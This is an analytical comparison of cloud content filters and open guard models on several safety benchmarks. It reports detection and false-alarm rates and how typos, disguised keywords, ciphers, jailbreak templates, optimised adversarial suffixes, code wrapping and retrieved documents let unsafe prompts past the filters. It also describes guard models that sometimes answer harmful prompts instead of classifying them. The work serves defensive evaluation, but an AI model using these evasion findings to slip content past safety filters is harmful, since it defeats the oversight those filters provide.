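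Something similar may explain why Granite Guardian's 3-billion-parameter model outscored the 5-billion-parameter one. On Instagram, the smaller model caught 85.4% of unsafe posts and flagged 52.7% of safe ones, while the larger caught 63.9% and flagged 22.1%. The smaller model flags posts more readily, which gives it a higher F1 score on a test where half of the items are unsafe.

This bias also affects the comparison between cloud-platform filters and guard models. A filter that flagged everything would score an F1 of 66.7 on POLY-GUARD. Bedrock and Llama Guard 4 each score below that in eleven of twelve columns. A low F1 here often means that a filter is cautious about flagging, which a company with mostly harmless traffic may prefer.

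### Comparing filters that raise equally many false alarms

If the cloud-platform filters differed only in being more cautious about flagging content, a guard model with the same FPR would miss just as much. The appendix has the data to check this for social media, and the next table covers Instagram. It shows hate speech separately because Azure's policy explicitly includes it, so a narrow policy can't fully explain any hate speech that Azure misses.

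| Filter | Hate speech: unsafe caught | Hate speech: safe flagged | All 23 categories: unsafe caught | All 23 categories: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 20.2% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 3.3% |
| OpenAI moderation (omni) | 41.7% | 1.8% | 13.1% | 3.2% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 45.3% | 5.9% | 26.6% | 8.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 45.3% | 0.9% | 35.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.8% | 5.0% | 45.3% | 6.6% |
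| Aegis Permissive | 89.1% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| WildGuard | 96.5% | 31.4% | 85.5% | 37.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 92.7% | 37.2% | 85.4% | 52.7% |

Across all categories, Llama Guard 2 and Azure flagged almost the same share of safe posts, but Llama Guard 2 caught nearly three times as many unsafe ones. Aegis Permissive caught almost twice as many unsafe posts as Bedrock, with slightly fewer false alarms. In both pairs, the guard model is better at telling safe posts from unsafe ones, and changing either system's threshold would not obviously remove the difference.

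Azure's results are worse on hate speech, a category that Microsoft advertises. It missed about 80% of hate-speech posts, while Llama Guard 2 missed 55% and flagged half as many safe posts as Azure did. The test deliberately includes veiled violations, so a stricter setting than Azure's default would probably catch more. Kang and colleagues tested only one setting per filter, so it is unknown how many more violations a stricter setting would catch or how many more false alarms it would raise.

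The pattern is the same on X as on Instagram, where Llama Guard might have an advantage because Meta makes the filter and owns the platform. Kang and colleagues chose Instagram for their comparison of Llama Guard's generations because its risk categories line up with Llama Guard's. On X, Azure caught 13.4% of unsafe posts and flagged 2.1% of safe ones, while the original Llama Guard caught 25.7% and flagged 1.5%. Bedrock caught 29.1% and flagged 8.7%, while Aegis Permissive caught 47.2% and flagged 6.4%.

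In the table, the filters with the lowest FNR also flagged many safe posts. Granite Guardian 3B flagged more than half of the safe Instagram posts, and WildGuard flagged 38%. Few companies could run a public service with that many false alarms. Ordinary posts should cause fewer, though, because a model derived these safe posts from unsafe ones.

The rate also depends heavily on the subject. In finance, Granite Guardian 3B's F1 of 90.4 and recall of 86.0% imply that it flagged about 4% of safe items. This estimate is fairly reliable because recall is high. The same calculation for Bedrock gives about 12%, which may be too high for the reasons above. The guard model therefore seems to have caught far more unsafe items than Bedrock in finance without raising more false alarms.

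These results are good evidence that several guard models detect more than Azure or Bedrock on unaltered text at a comparable cost. But they come from one research group with a link to a competing vendor, and Wavestone scored the cloud providers' filters near the top, so the gap needs confirmation on other data.

### Fourteen guard models on another dataset

A newer benchmark, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), tested fourteen downloadable filters on 79,331 English texts and shows how much a guard model's score can change with the data. All three researchers work at Domyn, a company with no model in the test. The benchmark did not include a cloud-platform filter, so it can't directly measure the gap between the two kinds.

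Harsh and colleagues combined four public datasets and kept only the items about violence, hate, self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. These categories match Azure's policy much more closely than POLY-GUARD's finance or legal items do. The table gives FNR and FPR for some of the models. The FPR figures are calculated from the reported precision and recall. The last column covers BeaverTails, a human-labelled dataset; the 11,553 items kept from it are all unsafe.

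| Guard model | FNR, all data | FPR, all data | FNR, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 16% | 46% | 5% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 53% | 7% | not reported |
| WildGuard | 26% | 33% | 7% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 31% | 25% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% | 12% | 35% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% | 11% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 75% | 7% | 64% |
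| MetaHateBERT | 84% | 10% | 90% |

Qwen Guard, from Alibaba, came first with a recall of 83.97%. It has three labels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. If the same answers are scored with "controversial" as safe, recall falls to 46.75%, the false negative rate (FNR) rises by 37 points, and the model drops to tenth place.

At the other end, GPT-OSS Safeguard, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, missed 75% of the unsafe texts, which the paper's abstract gives as the upper limit for the large models. MetaHateBERT missed 84%, but it is a small classifier trained only to detect hate speech, and most of the test covers other kinds of content.

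Harsh and colleagues argue that recall should be the main measure because missing harmful content is more dangerous than flagging safe content. That may be right for some products, but ranking by recall alone favours filters that flag a lot. Qwen Guard, for example, ranks first on recall but also flags 46% of the safe texts.

The labels are also a problem, because most of them come from a cloud service. All of the safe texts and 73% of the unsafe ones are from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text labelled using Perspective, a service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. A text counted as unsafe if the highest of its seven scores was above 0.5. On these texts, a guard model is therefore marked wrong whenever it disagrees with Perspective, and Perspective itself would have scored nearly perfectly.

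Measured precision depends heavily on the cut-off for counting content as unsafe. About 91% of the benchmark is unsafe at a cut-off of 0.3, but only about 24% is at 0.7. Qwen Guard gives the same answers at both settings, yet its precision falls from 96.5% to 33.8%. The ranking of the best models stays stable, which gives some confidence in their order but not in their error rates.

Each score also averages the toxicity of a prompt and its continuation. Harsh and colleagues list evaluating only prompts as a limitation. If the filters received only the prompt, some will have been marked as missing harm that appeared only in the continuation.

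The BeaverTails results avoid this problem because people supplied the labels. Every model in the table except MetaHateBERT missed a smaller share of the BeaverTails items than of the full set. The drop is largest for Llama Guard 4, from 67% to 37%. The benchmark includes no safe items from BeaverTails, so these results can't show false alarm rates.

ShieldGemma 2B is the most useful case for judging POLY-GUARD, where it missed 97% of unsafe messaging posts and every unsafe item in finance. Here it missed 55% of all unsafe texts, 35% of those in BeaverTails and 4% of those about self-harm. Some of the difference comes from the harms each benchmark covers, and some may come from how each team prompted the model. Since a near-zero score on one benchmark can be misleading, Azure's near-zero scores on POLY-GUARD may also mislead, particularly outside Azure's four harm categories.

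### Hate speech without obvious keywords

Indirect language is hard for filters even when nobody is trying to evade them. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues at German universities and research institutes audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries from four datasets. They treated each service as a closed box, so they only needed to send it text and read the answer.

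Implicit hate speech attacks a group without using slurs or threats. One example in the ToxiGen dataset ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. It names no group and contains no offensive word, but readers will still understand the insult.

All five services let too much implicit hate speech through, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged too much legitimate text, including replies that argue against hate speech and reclaimed slurs. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words for group identities, such as "black", to predict hate. A filter that does this will flag a harmless sentence that mentions a minority and miss a hateful one that avoids the word.

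This is evidence of bias and poor coverage rather than of failure under attack, because nobody rewrote these texts to get them past a filter. Still, an obvious first step for someone trying to evade such a service is to leave out the identity term, since the message keeps most of its meaning without it.

The audit mostly covers different services from the other benchmarks. It tests Microsoft's old Azure Content Moderator rather than Azure AI Content Safety, and Amazon Comprehend, a general text-analysis service, rather than Bedrock Guardrails. The other three services are Google's Natural Language API, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. The audit includes no guard models, so it doesn't show whether one would have handled the same texts better.

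Harsh and colleagues claim to have found a similar weakness in a guard model. They report that Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of texts in "explicit" categories and 83% in "implicit" ones, and suggest that it matches keywords instead of understanding meaning. A likelier explanation is that it flags serious hazards, and that rude language isn't among them. The reported figures fit only if the implicit group consists of harassment, threats and profanity. Profanity is explicit, and a keyword filter should be good at catching it, but Llama Guard 4 missed 88% of it.

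In one older comparison, a commercial service came out ahead. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues ran Perspective and several downloadable hate-speech classifiers through HateCheck, a set of tests for specific abilities such as handling negation. Perspective had fewer faults than the downloadable classifiers, though it also struggled with negation, reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech. This shows that the commercial filter isn't always the weaker one, but it doesn't contradict POLY-GUARD, because those classifiers were not guard models of the kind that companies now put around chatbots.

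## How much guard models lose when inputs are perturbed

Several guard models catch far more unaltered harmful text than Azure or Bedrock do, so their detection rates can fall further when the text is perturbed. The drop ranges from almost nothing to nearly all of a model's detection rate, depending on the model and the kind of perturbation.

### POLY-GUARD's attack test

Kang and colleagues tested added-context attacks on the five of their nineteen filters that they describe as the most advanced. These are four guard models and LLM Guard, which ran on GPT-4o. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only items that all five filters had caught before the attack.

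| Filter | Average ASR | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 3.6% (finance) | 35.6% (GDPR) |
| LLM Guard | 64.5% | 33.2% (finance) | 99.1% (GDPR) |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% | 42.0% (finance) | 89.2% (education) |
| MD-Judge 2 | 77.6% | 52.9% (law) | 97.0% (code) |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% | 67.4% (EU AI Act) | 99.7% (education) |

None of the five tested is a cloud-platform filter, so the test doesn't show whether cloud filters or specialised guard models are more robust under attack.

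In the messaging column, WildGuard caught 85.1% of unaltered unsafe posts. The attack then got 18.3% of the caught posts through, which would leave WildGuard catching roughly 70%. Granite Guardian 5B caught 65.5% before the attack, and 98.9% of those posts then got through, which would leave it catching less than 1%. WildGuard would therefore still catch more under attack than Bedrock, which caught 27.9% of unaltered posts. These estimates probably overstate what both guard models would catch, because posts that only some of the five filters caught are likely to be easier to disguise.

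Some of WildGuard's apparent robustness may come from flagging readily. It flagged 38% of safe Instagram posts even without an attack, and the attack test contains no safe items. Measuring how much this contributes would require testing WildGuard on safe posts with the same added text.

Kang and colleagues also found that attacks worked less often on serious violations. On the EU AI Act items, all five filters held up better on practices the law prohibits outright than on less strictly regulated ones, and WildGuard's ASR on the prohibited practices was close to zero. They suggest that severe cases are clearer in meaning and that developers do more robustness training on them. If so, a test of only blatant requests will understate the losses on subtler ones.

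### Typos and disguised keywords

Granite Guardian's results differ in a test that includes matched safe prompts. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, November 2025) compared fifteen models: thirteen guard models and a general-purpose Mistral model counted twice, once for each of two prompts. The two researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, also made GuardBench, and have no filter to sell. They used 100 plainly unsafe prompts from the public SimpleSafetyTests set and 100 safe prompts as a control, and they left out commercial services.

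They altered the keywords in each prompt with five kinds of typo and six kinds of disguise. They also wrote a veiled version of each unsafe prompt by hand, because automatic methods often changed the meaning. The "worst" columns below assume an attacker who picks the most damaging version of each prompt, so a prompt counts as missed if any version gets past the model.

| Guard model | FNR, unaltered | FNR, worst typo | FNR, worst disguise | FNR, veiled wording | FPR, safe prompts with typos |
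|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 40–62% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 2% | 2% | 7% | 7–27% |
| Aegis Defensive | 0% | 24% | 30% | 21% | 1–3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 32% | 0–2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 50% | 65% | 50% | 0% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 47% | 64% | 39% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 49% | 0% |

Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for 56% of guard-model downloads from Hugging Face by the researchers' count, missed 1% of harmful prompts without typos and 20% with the worst typo for each prompt. Part of that rise comes from giving the attacker five tries; with any single kind of typo, the model missed 6% to 13%. The test used 100 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for the 20% figure is roughly 13% to 29%.

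Granite Guardian did clearly best on unsafe prompts, with none of its four versions missing more than 5% with the worst typo. But the same models also flagged between 7% and 62% of safe prompts with typos, compared with 1% to 3% of unaltered safe prompts. A filter can get a low FNR on misspelled text by treating misspelling as a sign of danger, and a test with only unsafe prompts cannot reveal this. The next table compares the shares of unsafe and safe prompts that each model flagged after the same alteration.

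| Guard model | Unaltered: unsafe / safe flagged | Mixed typos | Look-alike characters | Simple cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 99% / 3% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 99% | 57% / 29% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 100% / 1% | 99% / 11% | 100% / 92% | 96% / 95% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 99% / 0% | 92% / 0% | 90% / 21% | 26% / 3% |

The difference between the two percentages in a cell measures how well a model tells unsafe prompts from safe ones. On unaltered text, it is 99 points for both Granite Guardian 3 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B. Mixed typos reduce it to 88 points for Granite Guardian and 92 for Llama Guard, while look-alike characters reduce it to 8 and 69. The safe control set therefore shows that Granite Guardian's apparent robustness to look-alike characters reflects a failure to distinguish prompts, since it blocks safe ones almost as often as unsafe ones.

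Whether that matters depends on the service. Few honest users write in cipher, so a company might be happy to block every encoded message, and it wouldn't need a guard model to do so. Blocking every message with a typo wouldn't work, because ordinary customers make typos all the time. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that cleaning up the input before classification could help.

The veiled prompts are well-formed English, so Granite Guardian's low false-negative rate on them can't come from a reaction to odd spelling. This is the study's best sign of real robustness, but the study included no veiled safe prompts, so the model may be flagging veiled wording whether or not it is harmful.

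Granite Guardian came first here on unsafe prompts, but POLY-GUARD ranked it last of five under attack. The two tests used different versions of the model and different prompts, but the choice of attack probably explains much of the reversal. Misspelling makes a text look stranger, which pushes Granite Guardian towards "unsafe", while POLY-GUARD's added text was designed to push it towards "safe". A robustness ranking based on one family of perturbations is therefore a poor guide to robustness against another.

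Guard models behave similarly in Russian. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared their own guard model with fourteen others on clean and obfuscated requests, including safe ones. They work for HiveTraceLab, the model's maker, and wrote the test set themselves, so their own model's score is suspect and the figures for other companies' models are more useful. With obfuscation, Qwen3Guard 8B's FNR rose from 8% to 15%, and its FPR from 3% to 5%. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful requests, with its FNR falling from 38% to 16%, but it also flagged more safe ones, with its FPR rising from 7% to 24%.

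HiveTraceLab had little success in fixing this problem through training. Over six rounds of added training data, changes that helped the model catch more obfuscated harmful requests repeatedly made it block more obfuscated harmless ones, and changes that reduced these wrongful blocks made it miss more harmful requests. The team kept the model at 0.6 billion parameters throughout, so the trade-off may be milder in larger models.

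### Role-play, code and optimised strings

Bassani and Sanchez also tried attacks that other researchers and internet users had developed to defeat chatbots' safety training. They placed each prompt in 84 jailbreak templates from online forums. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the unsafe prompts, averaged over the templates. But every unsafe prompt got past it in at least one template, and the same was true of nine of the fifteen models. A low average ASR can therefore hide a filter's weakness against an attacker who has time to try many templates.

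Granite Guardian, MD-Judge and Aegis Defensive resisted the templates much better, missing at most 8% of unsafe prompts in any of the 84 templates. But they also flagged many safe requests in the same templates. MD-Judge flagged 89%, Aegis Defensive 52% and the versions of Granite Guardian between 22% and 85%, compared with 8% for Llama Guard 3 8B. The attack detectors in BELLS-O also flagged many safe requests.

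The models were worse at detecting unsafe requests hidden inside programming tasks. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 87 of the 100 unsafe prompts in at least one of eight variants, and nine of the fifteen models missed each of the 100 in at least one variant.

The most damaging attack added strings optimised with Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Bassani and Sanchez optimised the strings against each guard model, whereas Cornacchia and colleagues had optimised theirs against a chatbot. Adding a single token, which is a word or part of one, fooled the models 44.5% of the time on average. With four tokens, every model missed at least 81% of the unsafe prompts. Granite Guardian's training data included strings of this type, yet its four versions still missed between 93% and 100%.

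This attack needs the model's weights to calculate which changes will help. Anyone can download a guard model's weights, including someone who plans to attack a company that uses it. The same person can't run the attack directly on Azure or Bedrock, although strings optimised on one model sometimes work on another. This gives cloud filters one built-in advantage, and a comparison that used only this attack would be unfair to guard models unless the attacker would know which one the company runs.

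All the unsafe prompts in the study were blatant, and Bassani and Sanchez warn against taking a good result as proof of general robustness. The failures are more informative than the successes, because a model that misses a lightly disguised blatant request is unlikely to do better on a subtle one.

The researchers also looked for signs that some models had been trained on particular attacks. When unsafe prompts were placed in one published role-play template, no version of Granite Guardian missed more than 2% of them. When the researchers reworded the template but kept its logic, Granite Guardian 3 2B went from missing none to missing 98%, and the other three versions missed between 29% and 52%. They conclude that Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma may have been trained on the original template or something like it.

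The rise alone doesn't prove this, because the reworded template was harder for other models too. Llama Guard 3 8B went from 15% to 68%, a larger increase than Granite Guardian 3 8B's rise from 0% to 29%. The results on safe prompts are stronger evidence. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every safe request in the original template, in all five of its settings, which suggests that it was recognising the template and largely ignoring the request inside it.

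### Do guard models fail on prompts they haven't seen?

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) argues that contamination, the presence of test items or close variants in a model's training data, could inflate guard models' scores on a whole benchmark. Young, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts. He left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Those restrictions may also help explain why so few researchers have attacked these services.

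Young compared guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Nine models did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. Young suggests that the cause is contamination or overfitting to public benchmarks.

Some of these drops in accuracy are exaggerated because the public set has a larger share of benign prompts, and most guard models pass nearly all of those. About 500 of the public prompts are benign, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that flagged nothing would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a 31-point drop unrelated to memorisation.

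Young's overall figures for harmful prompts make it possible to work out recall for each group. The ranges below allow for any number of correct answers on the ten new benign prompts. (The paper's counts by source add up to 1,545, so the calculation uses its totals by label, which do add up to 1,445.)

| Guard model | Reported fall in accuracy | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
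| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 45.6 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard caught nine in ten harmful public prompts but about one in three new ones, so its drop in accuracy reflects a real loss in detection. Llama Guard 3 8B detected harmful prompts poorly in both groups, with almost no drop between them. Its overall accuracy was higher on the public prompts only because of the benign ones.

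It is reasonable to suspect that the models whose scores fell had been trained on the public jailbreak prompts. Developers can easily collect these prompts, and the models that scored highest on them had the largest drops. But the same pattern would appear if the new prompts were harder, because the scores of filters that are good at spotting explicit requests can drop the most when requests are no longer explicit.

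The new prompts were of a different kind from the public ones. Many present a request as corporate security work or academic research and avoid openly harmful words. Across all the models, prompts framed as business requests got through 87% of the time and those framed as research 74%. Among the public prompts, forum jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 got through 46% of the time, compared with 8% to 24% for the categories of JailbreakBench, a set of mostly direct requests. Both sources were public, so novelty can't explain that difference.

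Some of the new prompts also have doubtful labels. Young's examples include a bereaved customer asking for a refund after the return period, and a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. The refund request may break a shop's rules, but it isn't harmful under the policy of any guard model in the test. The chemicals question is standard safety advice. The categories these examples illustrate had false-negative rates above 80%, meaning that filters passed most of the prompts labelled harmful, and these counted as misses. Young reports very high agreement between the labellers (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but that shows only that they applied the same standard, not that the filters' makers had promised to enforce it.

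To tell whether contamination or harder prompts caused the gap, a tester would need new prompts that match the public ones in topic, bluntness and type of attack. Young didn't have such a set, and he acknowledges that the gap could come from a change in the kind of prompt rather than from memorisation. His results are good evidence that a high score on public jailbreaks doesn't guarantee a high score on politely worded requests, but they are weak evidence about what causes the gap.

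Llama Guard 3 8B's detection rate varies widely with the choice of prompts. It caught 99% of SimpleSafetyTests in evaluations by Bassani and Sanchez and by Oblakov and colleagues, but only 21.8% of Young's harmful prompts. Most of Young's prompts came from jailbreak collections, where a prompt may tell a chatbot to drop its rules without asking for anything harmful. Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content, so some of its failures came from being tested on prompt attacks instead, as also happened with Azure in the MoJE study.

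Young also found a failure he calls "helpful mode", in which a guard model answers the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Some of the answers contained the harmful material that the model should have blocked. How serious this is in practice depends on whether the surrounding software treats an unreadable verdict as "unsafe", treats it as "safe" or crashes. Young wrote the prompts that asked each model for a classification, and these may have contributed to the failures, since ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy varied by 20.7 points across seven prompt formats.

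Unreadable answers may also affect Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's ranking as the model with the smallest fall. Young reports that it caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and says at one point that it let 12.5% through. If both figures are right, more than a third of the harmful prompts were neither caught nor let through.

### Checking the training data

A model's maker can test for contamination directly by searching the training data. Oblakov and colleagues did this for their own model and found that the training data overlapped with several test sets, including at least 27.1% of their Russian prompt-injection set, 21.3% of the prompts in NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 and 10.0% of the attack prompts in S-Eval, a large public safety benchmark. The model caught 99.9% of the attacks in the Russian set.

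The finished model missed 9% of 156 Russian attack prompts that had been set aside before development and were run only once. Almost all the misses were jailbreaks, and it caught all 22 prompt injections, so the near-perfect score on injections may be largely deserved despite the overlap. Its false-alarm rate on harmless chatbot replies changed much more, from 4% on the test set used in development to 56% on the reserved set.

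An error in their training process shows how specific robustness can be. The training data and the test used slightly different versions of one spelling change, with different substitutes for a handful of letters, and the model missed 67.5% of harmful requests altered in this way. After the team matched the two versions and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. The rebalancing may account for some of the improvement, but a model that has learned to recognise one spelling change evidently can't be relied on to recognise a very similar one.

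S-Eval may also favour YuFeng-XGuard, a family of guard models from 2026, because at least five people worked on both. In the tests by Oblakov and colleagues, both sizes of YuFeng-XGuard caught 95% of S-Eval's attack prompts. HiveTraceLab's own model, with its known overlap, came next at 80%, and Qwen3Guard 8B caught 68%. This doesn't prove that YuFeng-XGuard was trained on the benchmark, because people who work on both a test and a model may build them around the same idea of harm.

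S-Eval applies ten attack strategies to its base prompts, so comparing recall on the two sets shows roughly how the attacks affect each guard model. Ten of the fifteen models lost 1 to 12 points of recall. The other five gained 9 to 16 points, including both versions of YuFeng-XGuard. Neither set has safe prompts to measure false positives, so some of these gains may come from flagging anything that looks like an attack. The losses on S-Eval are much smaller than those in POLY-GUARD, where the attackers refined the added text until it worked.

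### Encoded prompts and what the model writes next

An average over ten strategies can also hide one that works very well. The benchmark *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests eighteen guard models in English and Chinese, using unsafe prompts from S-Eval and safe ones from real conversations. It includes no cloud-platform filter. The researchers are at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, and they received a gift from Google, which makes two of the models tested.

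Four language models responded to 1,993 prompts, and each guard model classified the prompts, the reasoning that the language models wrote before answering, and the final answers. The average F1 was 75.8 for prompts, 70.5 for final answers and 66.3 for reasoning. WildGuard's F1 fell from 86.4 on prompts to 59.6 on reasoning, so its robustness in POLY-GUARD may not carry over to reasoning.

Encoded prompts caused the most trouble. The table gives F1 for two of the strongest models. (PolyGuard here is the guard model, not the POLY-GUARD benchmark.)

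| Guard model | Reasoning, all prompts | Reasoning, encoded prompts | Final answer, all prompts | Final answer, encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 84.3 | 38.9 | 86.1 | 35.2 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 82.6 | 15.3 | 84.2 | 29.9 |

These results suggest that an output filter may not reliably catch what an input filter misses when the prompt is encoded. But F1 may overstate the failure. Small language models sometimes fail to decode a prompt and so write nothing harmful. If only a few responses to encoded prompts were unsafe, even a modest number of false alarms would lower F1 sharply. Wu and colleagues also sampled 1% of the prompts in each group at random, so they were not comparing plain and encoded versions of the same requests. The drop is consistent with Bassani and Sanchez's cipher results, but it doesn't measure robustness loss.

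### When harmless documents change the verdict

A guard model's verdict can also change when nobody is trying to fool it. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a collection of documents and add what they find to the user's question before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how adding such documents to a guard model's input affects its verdicts. The researchers ran Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two open OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. Some of the researchers work at Oracle and Amazon Web Services, and the study didn't include Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails.

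On average across the five models, the passages reversed 10.9% of verdicts on questions. An average of 72% of a model's reversals were from right to wrong, and its FNR rose by about 7 points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. The passages changed 24% of its verdicts, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse, which raised its FNR by roughly 19 points even though the text contained no attack.

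When the models judged answers instead of questions, the passages reversed 8.4% of verdicts. The researchers had no labels for the answers, so they checked 150 of the reversals by hand and found that 64% had changed from right to wrong.

She and colleagues also tried 1,569 safe questions that filters tend to flag by mistake. Adding the passages reversed about 14% of the verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse, so false alarms fell overall. The encyclopaedia text seems to have pushed the models towards "safe" whatever the question was, while odd spelling pushed Granite Guardian towards "unsafe". In both cases, changes irrelevant to whether a request was harmful altered the verdict, and measuring only one type of error would have made some of the models appear to improve.

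One passage caused most of the effect, and adding more made little difference. Two obvious remedies didn't help much. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason longer reduced reversals by about 0.5 points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Telling the models to ignore retrieved documents reduced reversals on questions for three of the five models, but for four of the five it increased the share that went from right to wrong.

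Developers can avoid the problem on the input side by sending the filter only the user's question. The documents then need a separate check for hidden harmful instructions, because the filter won't see them.

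## How cloud filters fared when both kinds were attacked

Published results for cloud filters under attack vary widely. Azure caught about 1 in 200 harmful prompts in one test and blocked at least 95% of attacks in another. Companies that sell or install filters ran most of these tests, and few of the tests included a guard model. Hardly any included an unaltered version of each attack, so they can show how much a filter caught under attack but not how much the alteration reduced detection. Cloud filters and guard models can both be evaded. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) found failures in both Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and open detectors such as Meta's Prompt Guard.

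### What Azure's scores in the Enkrypt AI test mean

The abstract of *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* names only commercial products, but the results also cover Llama Guard and a few other open models. Both kinds of filter therefore faced the same attack prompts. Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing filter, used five sets:

- SAGE is a synthetic set of harmful prompts that the same team published in 2024.
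- WildJailbreak is a public collection of jailbreaks.
- "Advanced jailbreaks" are prompts that had already worked against models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Enkrypt AI compiled them.
- "Long prompts" are jailbreaks that bury or scatter the important instructions in a long text, because many filters read only a limited number of tokens. Enkrypt AI put this set together too.
- SafeGuard Prompt Injection is a public set of attempts to override a model's instructions.

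| Filter | SAGE | WildJailbreak | Advanced jailbreaks | Long prompts | SafeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.077 | 0.773 | 0.816 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.835 | 0.608 | 0.706 | 0.432 | 0.702 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.994 | 0.819 | 0.854 |
| Llama Guard | 0.897 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.494 | 0.868 |
| Enkrypt AI's own API | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

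These scores are weighted F1, which differs from the ordinary F1 used so far. It combines the F1 for catching unsafe prompts with the F1 for passing safe ones, in proportion to how common each kind is:

Weighted F1 = share unsafe × F1 (unsafe) + share safe × F1 (safe)

A filter that flags nothing can therefore get a fair score if the set contains enough safe prompts. If a share s of the prompts is safe, its score is 2s² / (1 + s), which is 0 on a set with only harmful prompts and 0.33 on a balanced one.

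Azure's score of 0.010 on SAGE almost certainly means that nearly all the prompts are harmful and that Azure missed nearly all of them. If all the prompts are harmful, the score depends only on recall, which would be about 0.5% for Azure, 81% for Llama Guard and 86% for Bedrock.

The long prompts seem to include both safe prompts and attacks. OpenAI's moderation API and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, both scored exactly 0.432 on them. Two such different systems would get the same score if neither flagged anything and about 59% of the prompts were safe. With that mix, Azure's score of 0.773 would mean that it caught about half of the attacks, assuming it raised no false alarms. Azure did much better on long prompts than on SAGE, but it probably detected fewer attacks than 0.773 suggests.

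Azure's scores also suggest that the team called its jailbreak detector. Azure did well on prompt injections, which rely on tricking the model, but missed almost everything in SAGE, where OpenAI's content filter did well. A jailbreak detector would produce this pattern, and Azure's jailbreak endpoint also caught none of the plainly harmful questions in the MoJE study. If Enkrypt AI did use that endpoint, the 0.010 score has little to do with how well Azure detects its four harm categories.

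The paper also leaves unclear what text the filters checked. In its formal procedure, each filter checks the chatbot's answer, but GPT-4o and the other general-purpose models are instructed to judge users' queries.

### Bedrock beat Llama Guard but flagged more safe prompts

In the only test here that gave commercial cloud filters and a well-known guard model the same attacks, Bedrock outscored Llama Guard on four of the five attack sets, by a wide margin on the advanced jailbreaks and long prompts. Azure scored far below Llama Guard overall and beat it only on the long prompts.

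Bedrock's lead came with false positives. Enkrypt AI also ran the filters on prompt sets that should contain nothing harmful, so the scores convert into false-positive rates.

| Filter | PHTest | Jailbreak look-alikes | Awesome ChatGPT Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 12% | 62% | 94% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 25% | 5% |

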